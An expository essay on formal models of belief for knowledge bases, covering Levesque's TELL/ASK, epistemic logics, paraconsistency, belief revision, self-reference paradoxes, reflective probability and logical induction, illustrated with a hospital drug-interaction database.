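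Across Bae's whole dataset, the models answered "inconsistent" for 64% of the circular systems that have no solution, but also for 43% of those that have one. A test made up only of real paradoxes would have given the models credit for their tendency to call circular systems inconsistent. Rewriting the statements as constraints is not enough to fix this, since the models then recognised only 16% of the real contradictions. Bae suggests passing the constraints to an external solver. With six speakers, there are only 64 combinations to check.

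## Specifying what a knowledge base believes

A truth predicate lets the hospital's system describe entries as true, but it doesn't determine which statements the system accepts. Suppose the store holds "Every drug that blocks aldehyde dehydrogenase interacts with alcohol" and "Disulfiram blocks aldehyde dehydrogenase", but has no row for disulfiram and alcohol. The designer has to decide whether the system believes that disulfiram interacts with alcohol, and also what it believes when two sources contradict each other.

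### TELL and ASK

Hector Levesque's *Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation* (1984) defines a knowledge base by what people can tell it and ask it, and leaves open how the software stores information. TELL takes a knowledge base and a sentence and returns an updated knowledge base. ASK takes a knowledge base and a sentence posed as a question, and returns "yes" if the sentence follows from what people have told the system, "no" if its negation follows, and "unknown" otherwise. By this definition, the system believes that disulfiram interacts with alcohol, even without a row for it, because the interaction follows from what people have told it. A program that stores tables and one that stores a graph count as the same knowledge base if they always give the same answers after being told the same sentences.

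Doctors may also ask what the system does *not* believe. If the hospital has told it only about disulfiram, it should report that it has no belief about metronidazole. But "the system believes that disulfiram interacts with alcohol" doesn't imply this, because the system may believe other things too. Levesque therefore added the notion of "only knowing", which sets both a lower and an upper limit on what the system believes. *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing Revisited* (2010) explains that the sentences the knowledge base doesn't believe are then exactly those it doesn't entail.

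Only knowing also supports conclusions that the system may later withdraw. In the standard example, which *Multi-Agent Only Knowing* repeats, someone who knows that birds typically fly, and knows nothing about Tweety except that it is a bird, can conclude that Tweety flies. For the hospital, the rule might be "If a drug's label warns against alcohol, and the system does not believe that there is no interaction, then there is one." If the system is told only this rule and that metronidazole's label warns against alcohol, it believes that metronidazole interacts with alcohol. If a curator then tells it that there is no interaction, the rule no longer applies and the system withdraws its earlier conclusion.

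### Possible worlds and the axioms of belief

Logicians usually make these ideas precise with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. If the only questions are whether disulfiram interacts with alcohol (D) and whether metronidazole does (M), there are four possible combinations of answers, and so four worlds. Telling the system D removes the two worlds in which D is false. The system believes a sentence if it is true in every world that remains. It now believes D, but it believes neither M nor its negation, since M is true in one remaining world and false in the other. The system "only knows" D if the remaining worlds are exactly those where D is true.

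Write Bφ for "the system believes φ". The logic known as KD45 takes its name from its four axioms:

- K: B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ). The system believes what follows from its beliefs.
- D: ¬B(φ ∧ ¬φ). It doesn't believe contradictions.
- 4: Bφ → BBφ. If it believes something, it believes that it does.
- 5: ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ. If it doesn't believe something, it believes that it doesn't.

Under a further rule, the system believes every theorem of the logic. If B is to mean "knows" instead of "believes", the designer replaces D with a stronger axiom, T, which is Bφ → φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* describes T as the claim that what is known is true. The resulting logic is S5, a common logic of knowledge.

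For a store with a single set of remaining worlds, axiom D requires that at least one world remain, and axiom T requires that the *actual* world remain. If a curator tells the system something false, TELL removes the actual world, and the system still satisfies all of KD45. The loss cannot be detected from the store alone, so a designer who specifies S5 is assuming that everything people tell the system is true. Many papers in this field, including *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing Revisited*, use "knowledge" and "belief" interchangeably, and a system called a "knowledge base" may hold only a consistent set of beliefs.

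KD45 even implies that, for every φ, the system believes Bφ → φ, or "if I believe φ, then φ is true". If the system believes φ, it also believes this conditional, because φ implies it. If it doesn't believe φ, axiom 5 makes it believe that it doesn't, and that belief also implies the conditional. A system full of errors would have the same confidence in its beliefs, so this confidence is not evidence of reliability.

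### Logical omniscience

Any sentence that follows from the system's beliefs is true in all the remaining worlds, however long the proof. The system therefore believes every consequence of what it has been told, a problem logicians call logical omniscience. No real program can do this, because no algorithm can always determine whether one sentence of full first-order logic follows from others.

*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) compares four remedies. One of them, algorithmic knowledge, suits a database well. The designer fixes a procedure with a limit, such as following chains of at most five rules, and counts the system as believing a sentence if the procedure returns "yes". A conclusion that takes six rules is therefore not a belief. The drawback is that two programs with the same information but different procedures can have different beliefs, which gives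 up some of what Levesque's definition achieved. The designer must also show separately that every "yes" follows from the stored information. The other remedies list the believed sentences explicitly, limit belief to sentences the system is "aware" of, or admit impossible worlds in which the laws of logic fail. The paper shows that the four remedies can describe the same states of belief in some settings but not in others, especially when probabilities are involved.

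### When two sources disagree

Now suppose that a curator enters M from the product label, and another enters ¬M from the double-blind study. Classical logic lets the system derive that disulfiram doesn't interact with alcohol:

1. M, from the label.
2. ¬M, from the study.
3. M ∨ ¬D, from line 1, because an "or" sentence follows from either of its parts.
4. ¬D, from lines 2 and 3, because one part of the "or" sentence is false.

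Any other sentence could take the place of ¬D. The first telling removes every world where M is false, and the second removes the rest. With no worlds left, every sentence is trivially true in all of them, so the system believes everything.

Logics that block this are called paraconsistent. The best known in computing comes from Nuel Belnap, whose *How a Computer Should Think* proposed that computers "should sometimes" use a four-valued logic. For each sentence, the system records separately whether anyone has told it the sentence is true and whether anyone has told it the sentence is false. Negation swaps the two records. An "or" sentence counts as told true if at least one part does, and as told false if both parts do. An "and" sentence counts as told true if both parts do, and as told false if at least one part does.

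| Sentence | Told true? | Told false? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | yes | yes | both |
| ¬M | yes | yes | both |
| D | yes | no | true |
| ¬D | no | yes | false |
| M ∨ ¬D | yes | yes | both |
| Tinidazole interacts with alcohol. | no | no | neither |

An inference is valid only if its conclusion counts as told true whenever all its premises do. Lines 2 and 3 of the derivation both count as told true, but ¬D doesn't, so the step to line 4 is invalid. The conflicting information about metronidazole therefore doesn't spread to conclusions about other things.

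Belnap's logic also blocks the same step where it would be useful. If a patient took either metronidazole or amoxicillin, and did not take metronidazole, a pharmacist would conclude that the patient took amoxicillin. The logic doesn't license this inference, since the records on metronidazole might conflict. *Belnap's First Degree Entailment (FDE) Logic*, a page from TPTP, a library for testing theorem provers, points out that the logic also lacks a proper conditional. If the designer writes "if p then q" as "not p or q", the system can't infer q from p and the conditional. A database with rules therefore needs extra machinery to handle them.

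Belnap's values describe what people have told the system, not what is true. Two curators may disagree about whether a patient reacts to a drug, but the patient can't both react and not react. Fulda's *A Classicist's Note on Two-, Three-, and Four-Valued Logic* treats two-valued logic as the logic of reality and four-valued logic as the logic of beliefs about reality. That reading seems right for a drug database, and it also explains why four values are not always enough. Suppose one hospital's system reports to a central server that M has the value "true", and another reports that M has the value "both". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* notes that the server's logic can't remain four-valued, because the server now has information about other systems' records. If it must record any combination of the four possible reports, it needs 2⁴ = 16 values.

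### Revising beliefs

A doctor who has to write a prescription can do little with a knowledge base that marks a sentence as both true and false. The alternative is to restore consistency by giving up some beliefs. The standard theory of how to do this is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. For a revision to be rational, the revised beliefs must include the new sentence and must be consistent if the new sentence is. If the new sentence contradicts no existing belief, the system adds it and draws the consequences.

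Suppose the system starts with three entries:

- Metronidazole's label warns against alcohol.
- If a drug's label warns against alcohol, the drug interacts with alcohol.
- Disulfiram interacts with alcohol.

The first two imply M. To accept ¬M, the system must first stop implying M while keeping as much as possible. It can drop either the entry about the label or the rule, and a selection function chooses between these options. If the function ranks them equally, the system keeps only the entry that survives under both, the one about disulfiram. (AGM itself works with sets that contain all their logical consequences, so slightly more would survive.) Then the system adds ¬M.

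A sensible curator would drop the rule, since anyone can read the label, but AGM's conditions don't require that choice. The designer must supply a ranking of which beliefs to protect, and a good ranking already reflects a judgment about which sources are reliable. AGM revision also always accepts the latest information. If the study arrives last, the system believes ¬M, and if someone then re-enters the claim from the label, it believes M again. Logic alone is not enough to estimate which source is right or to show that repeated revision leads to the truth.

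### A language model as the source

*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025; extended in 2026) replaces the curators with a language model and uses a paraconsistent logic related to Belnap's. When the reasoning program needs a value for a simple statement, it queries the model separately on whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. The program repeats each query several times, takes the majority answer, and stores the resulting pair permanently. The result is a "glut" if the model can do both and a "gap" if it can do neither. For example, a model could neither verify nor refute the claim that America was discovered in 1492, because the answer depends on who counts as the discoverer.

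Allen and colleagues prove that the logic stays sound and complete, which means that its proof rules still derive exactly the valid inferences. The proof works because the rules depend only on how "and", "or" and "not" combine values, and the model's answers, once the program has stored them, are an ordinary assignment of values. It would therefore work equally well for a model that answered at random. Allen and colleagues state that their theorems don't concern the quality of the answers.

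The quality test used six language models and 400 questions from each of two factual benchmarks. Asking both questions raised the average score (macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1) by 0.062 over asking for a single verdict. But the method gave a definite verdict on only 50–59% of items, while the single-verdict method had to give one on every item, so some of the gain may come from skipping hard questions. The models differed widely in how they failed. On one benchmark, GPT models produced gluts 59.0% of the time and almost no gaps, while Claude models produced 19.6% gluts and 30.4% gaps. So "both" may reflect a model's tendencies more than a real conflict in the evidence. All six models are much weaker than those of late 2026, and the rates have probably changed.

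Allen and colleagues also built a medication-safety knowledge base with 28 rules and 200 facts, and deliberately made some of the rules false. One rule implied that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The program derived 712 further statements and asked GPT-4o about each. It found 92 conflicts between the rules and the model, including 25 opioids that the rules classed as non-addictive and 11 beta-blockers that they classed as safe in asthma. None of these conflicts spread to unrelated statements. Ordinary tools for debugging such databases look for logical contradictions, so they would miss a rule that is consistent but false. The program can catch such a rule because it draws on the model's medical information. But we can call the 92 conflicts errors in the rules only because we already know, for example, that opioids are addictive. If the knowledge base and the model disagreed about metronidazole,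 the designer would only have one more source that disagrees.

Unlike AGM, the method doesn't try to remove gluts, which Allen and colleagues regard as legitimate records of the model's inconsistency. If outside evidence suggests a stored answer is out of date, the program can delete it and ask again.

### Belief as a predicate of sentences

So far B has been an operator, which attaches directly to a sentence as "not" does. A designer may prefer a predicate that applies to the *names* of sentences, as a truth predicate does. The system needs such a predicate to express generalisations such as "The pharmacist knows everything that the database believes", which require a variable ranging over sentences. Richard Montague showed in 1963 that treating knowledge as a predicate of this kind is dangerous, and Richmond Thomason showed the same for belief in 1980.

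Bolander, in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge*, sets out the axioms. For knowledge there are four, with K(⌜φ⌝) meaning "the system knows φ":

- K(⌜φ⌝) → φ. What the system knows is true.
- K(⌜K(⌜φ⌝) → φ⌝). The system knows each instance of that principle.
- K(⌜φ → ψ⌝) → (K(⌜φ⌝) → K(⌜ψ⌝)). It knows what follows from its knowledge.
- K(⌜φ⌝) for every theorem φ of arithmetic.

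All four look reasonable, but they are inconsistent when added to arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives the following full proof.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence λ such that λ ↔ ¬K(⌜λ⌝). It is equivalent to the statement that the system doesn't know it.
2. Since what the system knows is true, K(⌜λ⌝) → λ.
3. From lines 1 and 2, K(⌜λ⌝) → ¬K(⌜λ⌝). Hence ¬K(⌜λ⌝).
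4. From lines 1 and 3, λ.
5. The system knows line 1, because it is a theorem of arithmetic, and it knows line 2 by the second axiom. It also knows what follows from them, so K(⌜λ⌝). This contradicts line 3.

For belief, the designer would drop the first axiom, since beliefs can be false, and add counterparts of axioms 4 and D from KD45. Line 5 still holds because it needs only premises that the system believes. So the system believes λ and, by axiom 4, believes that it believes λ. But it also believes that λ implies that it doesn't believe λ. It therefore believes a contradiction, which axiom D forbids. This result, due to Thomason, applies directly to KD45, which implies the second axiom, as shown above. The same principles are consistent when belief is an operator instead of a predicate.

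These paradoxes may be versions of the liar rather than new ones. Knowledge includes truth, and a commenter on Schwarz's *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* shows that the rest of the concept contributes little to the argument. If we replace "known" with "true, and the sky is blue", almost the same argument "proves" that the sky isn't blue. Thomason's version is harder to dismiss in this way because it doesn't assume that beliefs are true, though it does assume that the system believes its own beliefs to be true.

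### Replies to Montague and Thomason

Many logicians concluded that belief should be an operator. An operator applies to sentences rather than to their names, so the diagonal lemma can't produce λ, and KD45 and S5 avoid the paradox. But this protection depends on the language's limited power of self-reference. Perlis showed in *Languages with Self-Reference II* that operator logics are no better off than predicate logics once they have equal powers of self-reference, and Grim (1993) also challenged the view that switching to operators is enough to escape the paradox. A designer who chooses operators and later adds a way to refer to arbitrary sentences may bring the problem back.

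Jim des Rivières and Levesque kept the predicate but restricted the axioms. In 1988 they proved that the axioms for knowledge and for belief are consistent if they apply only to "regular" sentences, in which the predicate is always attached to a particular quoted sentence and never to a variable. Bolander's proof shows that this works because evaluating a regular sentence removes one layer of quotation at a time and so must end, whereas evaluating a liar sentence leads back to the same sentence. Even the T-sentences are consistent for regular sentences.

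"The curator believes that the database is right about disulfiram" is regular, but the restriction excludes some other sentences a hospital would want. Bolander's example is "The user believes that the system only utters what it believes", which is close to the ordinary definition of an honest system. Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus extended the result in 1998 to cover such sentences, if the variable ranges only over a designated set of sentences. In Bolander's construction, that set contains only the regular ones. The system can therefore express a belief in its own honesty about ordinary medical statements, but not about every sentence it could produce.

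*A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge* (Gorbow 2025) instead changes how the axioms connect knowledge with truth. Gorbow's theory has a single knowledge predicate that applies to all sentences, and a separate truth predicate governed by the Friedman–Sheard theory, FS. It replaces "if the system knows φ, then φ" with "if the system knows φ, then φ is true". FS allows φ to be inferred from "φ is true" only when "φ is true" is a theorem, which blocks line 2 of Montague's proof. Gorbow proves that the theory is consistent. But because it contains all of FS, it is also ω-inconsistent: for some property, it proves that some number has the property, but also proves, for each particular number, that the number lacks it.

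## Giving a system probabilities about its own probabilities

The paradoxes of Montague and Thomason concern systems that either believe a sentence or don't. A system with credences can instead give a paradoxical sentence an intermediate value such as 1/2. This preserves some principles of self-knowledge, but mostly in approximate form.

### Why the system needs credences about its credences

The hospital's system has a credence of 0.4 that metronidazole interacts with alcohol. A doctor might ask whether more computation is likely to change that number, or how many of the entries with credences above 0.9 are false. To answer, the system must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

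The designer could use a separate probability symbol for each level of language, as with typed truth, or treat "it is at least 90% probable that" as an operator. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, argues that neither approach can easily express generalisations such as "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief" (non-extremal degrees are those other than 0 and 1). To express these, the designer needs a probability predicate, just as with belief. In a language with arithmetic, the diagonal lemma then produces sentences that refer to their own probabilities.

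Such sentences also describe situations that could arise in practice. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts an example in which Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if her credence that she will get the promotion is below 1/2. A prediction system can be in Alice's position when people act on its output. Suppose the hospital's system predicts which patients on disulfiram will drink, and a nurse phones every patient whose predicted probability is at least 1/2. One patient will drink if and only if nobody phones, so he drinks if the system reports 0.3 and stays sober if it reports 0.7. Banning self-referential sentences from the language would not make it easier to predict what he will do.

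### The reflection principle

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a way for a language to contain a probability function for its own sentences. They were partly trying to get around Löb's theorem, which seems to stop a system from trusting a successor that uses the same mathematics. In a draft excerpted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), they object that constructions like Kripke's leave too much undecided, because many ordinary statements about the system get no value, as well as the paradoxical ones. Giving these statements probabilities would keep more information about them.

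Let P be a function that assigns a number to every sentence of a language. P is coherent if we can spread a total weight of 1 over the possible interpretations of the language so that P(φ) is the weight of the interpretations in which φ is true. The language contains a symbol for P, so its sentences can refer to the probability of φ as P(⌜φ⌝). We say that P is certain of φ if P(φ) = 1.

Ideally, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b, P(φ) would lie between a and b if and only if P assigned probability 1 to the statement that it did. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why no coherent P can satisfy this. Let H be a sentence equivalent to "P(⌜H⌝) < 1". If P(H) is below 1, then P assigns probability 1 to "P(⌜H⌝) < 1" and so to H, which is a contradiction. If P(H) is 1, then P also assigns probability 1 to "P(⌜H⌝) < 1", so by the "if" half of the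 principle P(H) is below 1, which is again a contradiction.

Christiano and colleagues keep only the other half:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

This is their reflection principle, and it covers every sentence, including those that contain the symbol P. It also limits P's errors about itself, because if P gives positive probability to "a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b", then P(φ) lies between a and b, inclusive.

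The patient on disulfiram corresponds to a sentence G that is equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1/2". We can find its probability by elimination.

- Suppose P(G) = 0.3. Then P is certain that P(G) lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and so that it is below 1/2. This is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, which contradicts the supposition. The same argument works for every value below 1/2.
- Suppose P(G) = 0.7. Then P is certain that P(G) lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and so that it is not below 1/2. P is therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) = 0, another contradiction. The same argument works for every value above 1/2.

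The only remaining possible value of P(G) is 1/2. By the reflection principle, P must then assign probability 1 to P(⌜G⌝) lying between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower interval around 1/2 that we can name. P doesn't assign probability 1 to P(⌜G⌝) being exactly 1/2, because it would then also assign probability 1 to G being false, and P(G) would be 0. Since G is equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1/2", P assigns probability 1/2 to P(⌜G⌝) being very slightly below 1/2, and probability 1/2 to its being exactly 1/2 or very slightly above.

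A reflective P can assign probability 1 to a false statement about itself. By the argument above, P(H) must be 1, so P assigns probability 1 to the false claim that P(H) is below 1. But P also assigns probability 1 to the claims that P(H) is above 0.999, above 0.9999 and so on, so the error is smaller than any positive fraction. One commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post announcing the result, found this limit modest because programmers don't rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers either.

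### Why a reflective P exists

Some P satisfies the principle for all sentences at once. Ruling out bad values for G doesn't show this, but a proof using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem does. The proof starts with a consistent base theory that doesn't mention P, such as arithmetic together with the drug entries. A function is called admissible if it is coherent and assigns probability 1 to every sentence in the base theory.

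1. For each admissible P, list all the correct statements of the form "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b".
2. Let f(P) be the set of admissible functions that are certain of every statement on P's list. These functions describe P correctly, but they may differ from P.
3. f(P) is never empty. Take an interpretation in which the base theory is true, and let the symbol P stand for the function P. Every statement on the list is true there, so the function that puts all its weight on this interpretation belongs to f(P).
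4. f(P) contains every weighted average of its members. If two functions are both certain of a statement, so is their average.
5. Suppose that functions P₁, P₂, … approach P, that Q₁ belongs to f(P₁), Q₂ to f(P₂) and so on, and that the Qs approach a function Q. Then Q belongs to f(P). If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₙ(φ) for every large enough n. Those Qₙ are therefore certain of the corresponding statement, and so is Q.

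The set of admissible functions is also closed under averages, and it is compact, which roughly means that every sequence of its members has a subsequence that converges to a member. Under these conditions, an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some P belongs to its own f(P). This P assigns probability 1 to every correct statement on its own list, as the reflection principle requires.

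Step 5 shows why the principle uses "<" instead of "≤". If P₁(φ), P₂(φ), … approach 1/2 from above, then "the probability of φ is at most 1/2" is correct for P but for none of the Pₙ, so the Qs can give it probability 0, and the argument fails.

### What the theorem does not provide

The base theory can be any consistent theory, even one that contains a false entry about disulfiram. The proof still gives a reflective P, which assigns probability 1 to the false entry and is almost exactly right about that probability. The principle concerns the probabilities P assigns to statements about its own probabilities, so it can't show that P is right about drugs.

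P also can't assign probability 1 to the reflection principle as a general law about itself. We used the principle, the coherence of P and the definition of H to prove that P(H) = 1. If P assigned probability 1 to all three, it would also assign probability 1 to the conclusion that P(H) = 1. But H is equivalent to the denial of that conclusion, so P(H) would be 0, which contradicts the proof. The hospital's system could therefore satisfy the principle without being able to tell a doctor with certainty that it does.

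Some functions that satisfy the principle can lead to bad decisions. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes an agent that must choose between two options. Option A pays 10 if a certain sentence is false and 0 otherwise, and option B pays 5. The sentence is like G but with a threshold of 0.1, so its probability is 0.1 and option A is worth 9 on average. The commenter argues that a coherent and reflective P can still lead the agent to choose B. This P assigns probability 1 to the agent choosing B, and it makes the sentence probable on the supposition that the agent chooses A. The principle barely constrains what P implies about choices to which it assigns probability 0. This would matter in a hospital if its system had already settled on a treatment and a doctor asked about the alternative.

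Finally, the proof shows that a reflective P exists but doesn't give a way to compute it. P is added to the language as a new symbol without a definition. Another early commenter suspected that this implicitly introduced a metalanguage.

### A limit-computable version

*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which presents work by Sam Eisenstat and a collaborator, replaces the new symbol with a formula, written in the language itself, that defines P. This P is limit-computable, meaning that a program can print a series of guesses for each probability that eventually settles on the right value, although there is no general way to tell when it has settled. Equivalently, a machine could compute P if it had an oracle that correctly reported whether any given program halts.

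Once P is defined, the base theory might prove facts about P that conflict with the probabilities that reflection requires. To prevent this, P's definition begins with a search for a proof, in the base theory, that P does *not* behave in some particular way on finitely many sentences. If the search finds such a proof, P behaves in exactly that way, and the base theory would then prove both that P behaves that way and that it doesn't. So if the theory is consistent, the search fails, and the theory can't rule out any finite pattern of behaviour. The definition then uses the halting oracle to build a reflective P, which exists by Kakutani's theorem.

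However, the base theory can prove very little about the P it defines. The post concedes that this weakens the main potential use of such a P, since an agent would want to reason about its own probabilities in detail. A commenter replied that the agent could learn about P from observation instead, as long as P doesn't assign probability 1 to false statements about itself.

No program can compute such a P to any desired precision. If one could, we could use it to compute better and better approximations to the probability of any sentence until they excluded either 0 or 1. A provable sentence has probability 1, so its approximations would exclude 0, and a refutable sentence has probability 0, so its approximations would exclude 1. This would give us a program that separates provable sentences from refutable ones, which is impossible for a theory that contains enough arithmetic.

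### Campbell-Moore's ranges of probability

Philosophers have worked on the same sentences with different aims. Campbell-Moore extends Kripke's construction to probability and does not assign a single probability to some sentences. The construction starts with a set of possible worlds, with weights at each world that represent what the agent there considers likely.

In Campbell-Moore's example, an urn holds 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws one and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. The model has three worlds, one for each colour. At the yellow world, the agent gives that world all the weight. At the blue and red worlds, the agent gives each of those two a weight of 1/2. In the first round of evaluation, "The ball is blue" becomes true at the blue world and false at the other two. In the second round, "The probability of blue is 1/2" becomes true at the blue and red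 worlds and false at the yellow one. The third round determines whether the agent is certain that this probability is 1/2.

Suppose a sentence is true at worlds with a total weight of 1/3, false at worlds with a total weight of 1/3, and undecided at the rest. Whatever happens at the undecided worlds, "its probability is at least 0.3" is true and "its probability is at least 0.7" is false, but "its probability is at least 0.5" stays undecided. The sentence therefore has a range of probabilities, from 1/3 to 2/3. If every sentence about probability starts as undecided, G stays undecided at every world, so its range is from 0 to 1.

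For the patient on disulfiram, Christiano and colleagues' P would give a probability of 1/2, while Campbell-Moore's system would report that it can't narrow the probability down at all. That report is less informative, but it distinguishes the case from an ordinary coin toss, which 1/2 alone does not. However, some laws of probability fail in Campbell-Moore's system. For example, "the liar sentence is true or it isn't" no longer has probability 1.

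The usual principle of introspection, "if the probability of φ is at least r, then the agent is certain that it is", conflicts with the laws of probability. Campbell-Moore uses Kripke's notion of truth to replace it with "if it is *true* that the probability of φ is at least r, then the agent is certain that it is". The new principle holds whenever the agents at all worlds are certain of their own weights. It requires nothing for an undecided statement, so G does not create a conflict.

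Campbell-Moore also points out that Christiano and colleagues' P badly violates the Gaifman condition, which says that the probability of "some number has the property ψ" is the limit of the probabilities of "0 has ψ, or 1 has ψ, …, or n has ψ" as n grows. For example, P gives probability 1 to the claim that P(H) is below 1, and therefore to the claim that P(H) is below 1 − 1/n for some number n. But P also gives probability 1 to the claims that P(H) is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on. It therefore gives probability 0 to "P(H) is below 1 − 1/n" for each particular n, and to any finite number of these claims joined by "or". This resembles the ω-inconsistency of the Friedman–Sheard theory. In Campbell-Moore's semantics, a suitable version of the Gaifman condition holds if the weights of worlds add up over infinite collections as well as finite ones.

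### Axioms for type-free probability

A machine that has to reason about probabilities needs axioms. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, keep classical logic and single values, and ask how much self-knowledge a minimal theory can include. Their theory, RKf, adds a probability symbol Pr to a theory of fractions that contains Peano arithmetic. A and B may be any sentences, including ones that contain Pr, unless stated otherwise:

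- Pr gives single values between 0 and 1.
- If A is a sentence of plain mathematics, without Pr, then Pr(A) = 1 if and only if A.
- Pr(A ∨ B) is at least as great as Pr(A) and Pr(B).
- Pr(A ∨ B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) − Pr(A ∧ B).
- Pr(¬A) = 1 − Pr(A).
- From a proof of A, infer Pr(A) = 1.

Under the rule in the last line, if the hospital system's designer adds "Disulfiram interacts with alcohol" as an axiom, the system can prove it and so becomes certain of it. Cieśliński and colleagues therefore treat empirical truths as extra premises, to which the rule doesn't apply. They also reject the principle that whatever has probability 1 is true, since one can be certain of something false.

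RKf cannot consistently include the axiom "if the system is certain of A, then it is certain that it is certain of A". The proof uses the sentence H again.

1. By the diagonal lemma, H is equivalent to "the system is not certain of H".
2. Line 1 is a theorem, so the system is certain of "if I am certain of H, then H is false". If the system is certain that it is certain of H, it is therefore certain that H is false.
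3. Suppose the system is certain of H. By the new axiom, it is certain that it is certain of H, and by line 2 it is certain that H is false. But H and its negation can't both have probability 1. So the system is not certain of H.
4. Line 3 states exactly what H states, so we have proved H.
5. By the rule, the system is certain of H, which contradicts line 3.

Line 5 applies the rule to a conclusion that depends on the new axiom. Cieśliński and colleagues note that the proof therefore doesn't exclude interpretations of RKf in which the principle is *true*. It only rules out adding the principle to the system as an axiom. The converse, "if the system is certain that it is certain of A, then it is certain of A", causes no contradiction.

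A more popular principle also fails. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen regarded it as uncontroversial that one's credence in A, conditional on that credence being r, should be r. Applied to H with r = 1, this means that if the system gives positive probability to being certain of H, then its credence in H, conditional on being certain of H, is 1. But H is false under that condition, so the system must give probability 0 to being certain of H. Being certain of H is equivalent to ¬H, so Pr(¬H) = 0 and Pr(H) = 1. Since we have now proved that Pr(H) = 1, the rule makes the system certain that Pr(H) = 1, which contradicts its giving probability 0 to being certain of H.

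All theorems of RKf are true under a standard interpretation, and it proves no new theorems of plain mathematics. Adding a version of the Gaifman condition produces a much stronger theory, which is consistent but ω-inconsistent. Cieśliński and colleagues consider ω-inconsistency almost as bad as inconsistency and reject the stronger theory.

### Logical induction

RKf requires a system to be certain of every theorem at once, which brings back logical omniscience. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes a logical inductor, a system that can be unsure about mathematics and learns over time. For example, a program may simulate how the liver clears metronidazole. Arithmetic determines the program's output, but the hospital may need a probability for that output before the simulation ends.

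On each day n, a logical inductor assigns a probability Pₙ(φ) to each sentence φ. We can treat this probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 dollar if φ is true. A separate program proves theorems one after another. A trader is an efficiently computable strategy for buying and selling tickets in response to the prices. It exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. An outcome counts as possible if the theorems proved so far haven't ruled it out. The logical induction criterion is that no trader exploits the market.

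An algorithm can meet this criterion by simulating more and more traders, limiting how much each can lose, and using a fixed-point theorem to find prices at which their combined trades can't make a substantial profit. The prices for any given day are computable, unlike Christiano and colleagues' P.

Many other guarantees follow from the criterion by similar arguments. Suppose a simple program lists one theorem per day, and the proofs lengthen so quickly that the theorem-prover falls further and further behind. If the theorems kept being priced below, say, 0.9 on the day they were listed, a trader could buy them each time and make unlimited profit. So their prices on the day of listing approach 1, even though the proofs come much later. The price of every sentence also converges over time, and the limiting prices are coherent.

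The criterion also handles sentences about the prices themselves. Let χₙ be equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 1/2". If the price were often clearly below 1/2, a trader could profit by buying, and if it were often clearly above, by selling. So the prices converge to 1/2 as n grows. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* compares this to a brain scanner that counts a claim as true exactly when your degree of belief in it is below 80%. Your degree of belief would end up so close to 80% that you couldn't tell whether the scanner would count the claim as true. Traders can't exploit the remaining uncertainty because their strategies must respond continuously to prices, which prevents them from switching from buying to selling at exactly 1/2. The strict inequalities in the reflection principle allow a similar small error.

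A logical inductor also trusts its future prices. Roughly, its present price for a sentence, conditional on its future price for that sentence being above 0.8, is at least about 0.8. This is an approximate relative of van Fraassen's principle. It avoids the contradiction because it replaces the sharp boundary at 0.8 with a gradual one and allows errors that vanish in the limit. Trusting one's future credences isn't always reasonable. In an example that Cieśliński and colleagues repeat, someone who expects to take a drug tomorrow that makes people believe they can fly shouldn't trust tomorrow's confidence that they can. A logical inductor's definition excludes such cases because the same algorithm produces all its prices, but a hospital computer with a software fault has no such guarantee.

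These results concern the long run. If we changed a logical inductor's prices in any way we liked on the first million days, it would still satisfy the criterion, so we can't judge from the criterion alone how good its answers are today. The criterion also relies on the theorem-prover for the correct answers. If that program starts from a false but consistent axiom about drugs, the prices will converge to certainty in the axiom.

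### The 2026 results on Putnam's program

The philosopher Hilary Putnam set two conditions for a theory of inductive reasoning. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible enough that one could build a learning machine from it. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) take the first condition to mean that the language contains arithmetic and the second to mean that the probability function is computable. They prove that several natural theories can't satisfy both.

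In a 1982 framework by Gaifman and Marc Snir, every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. A formula of arithmetic that defined these probabilities would therefore also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. So no such formula exists, and no program can compute the probabilities. Gaifman and Snir proposed requiring definability only for the probabilities of simple sentences about observations, which determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this abandons the arithmetic that made the language rich.

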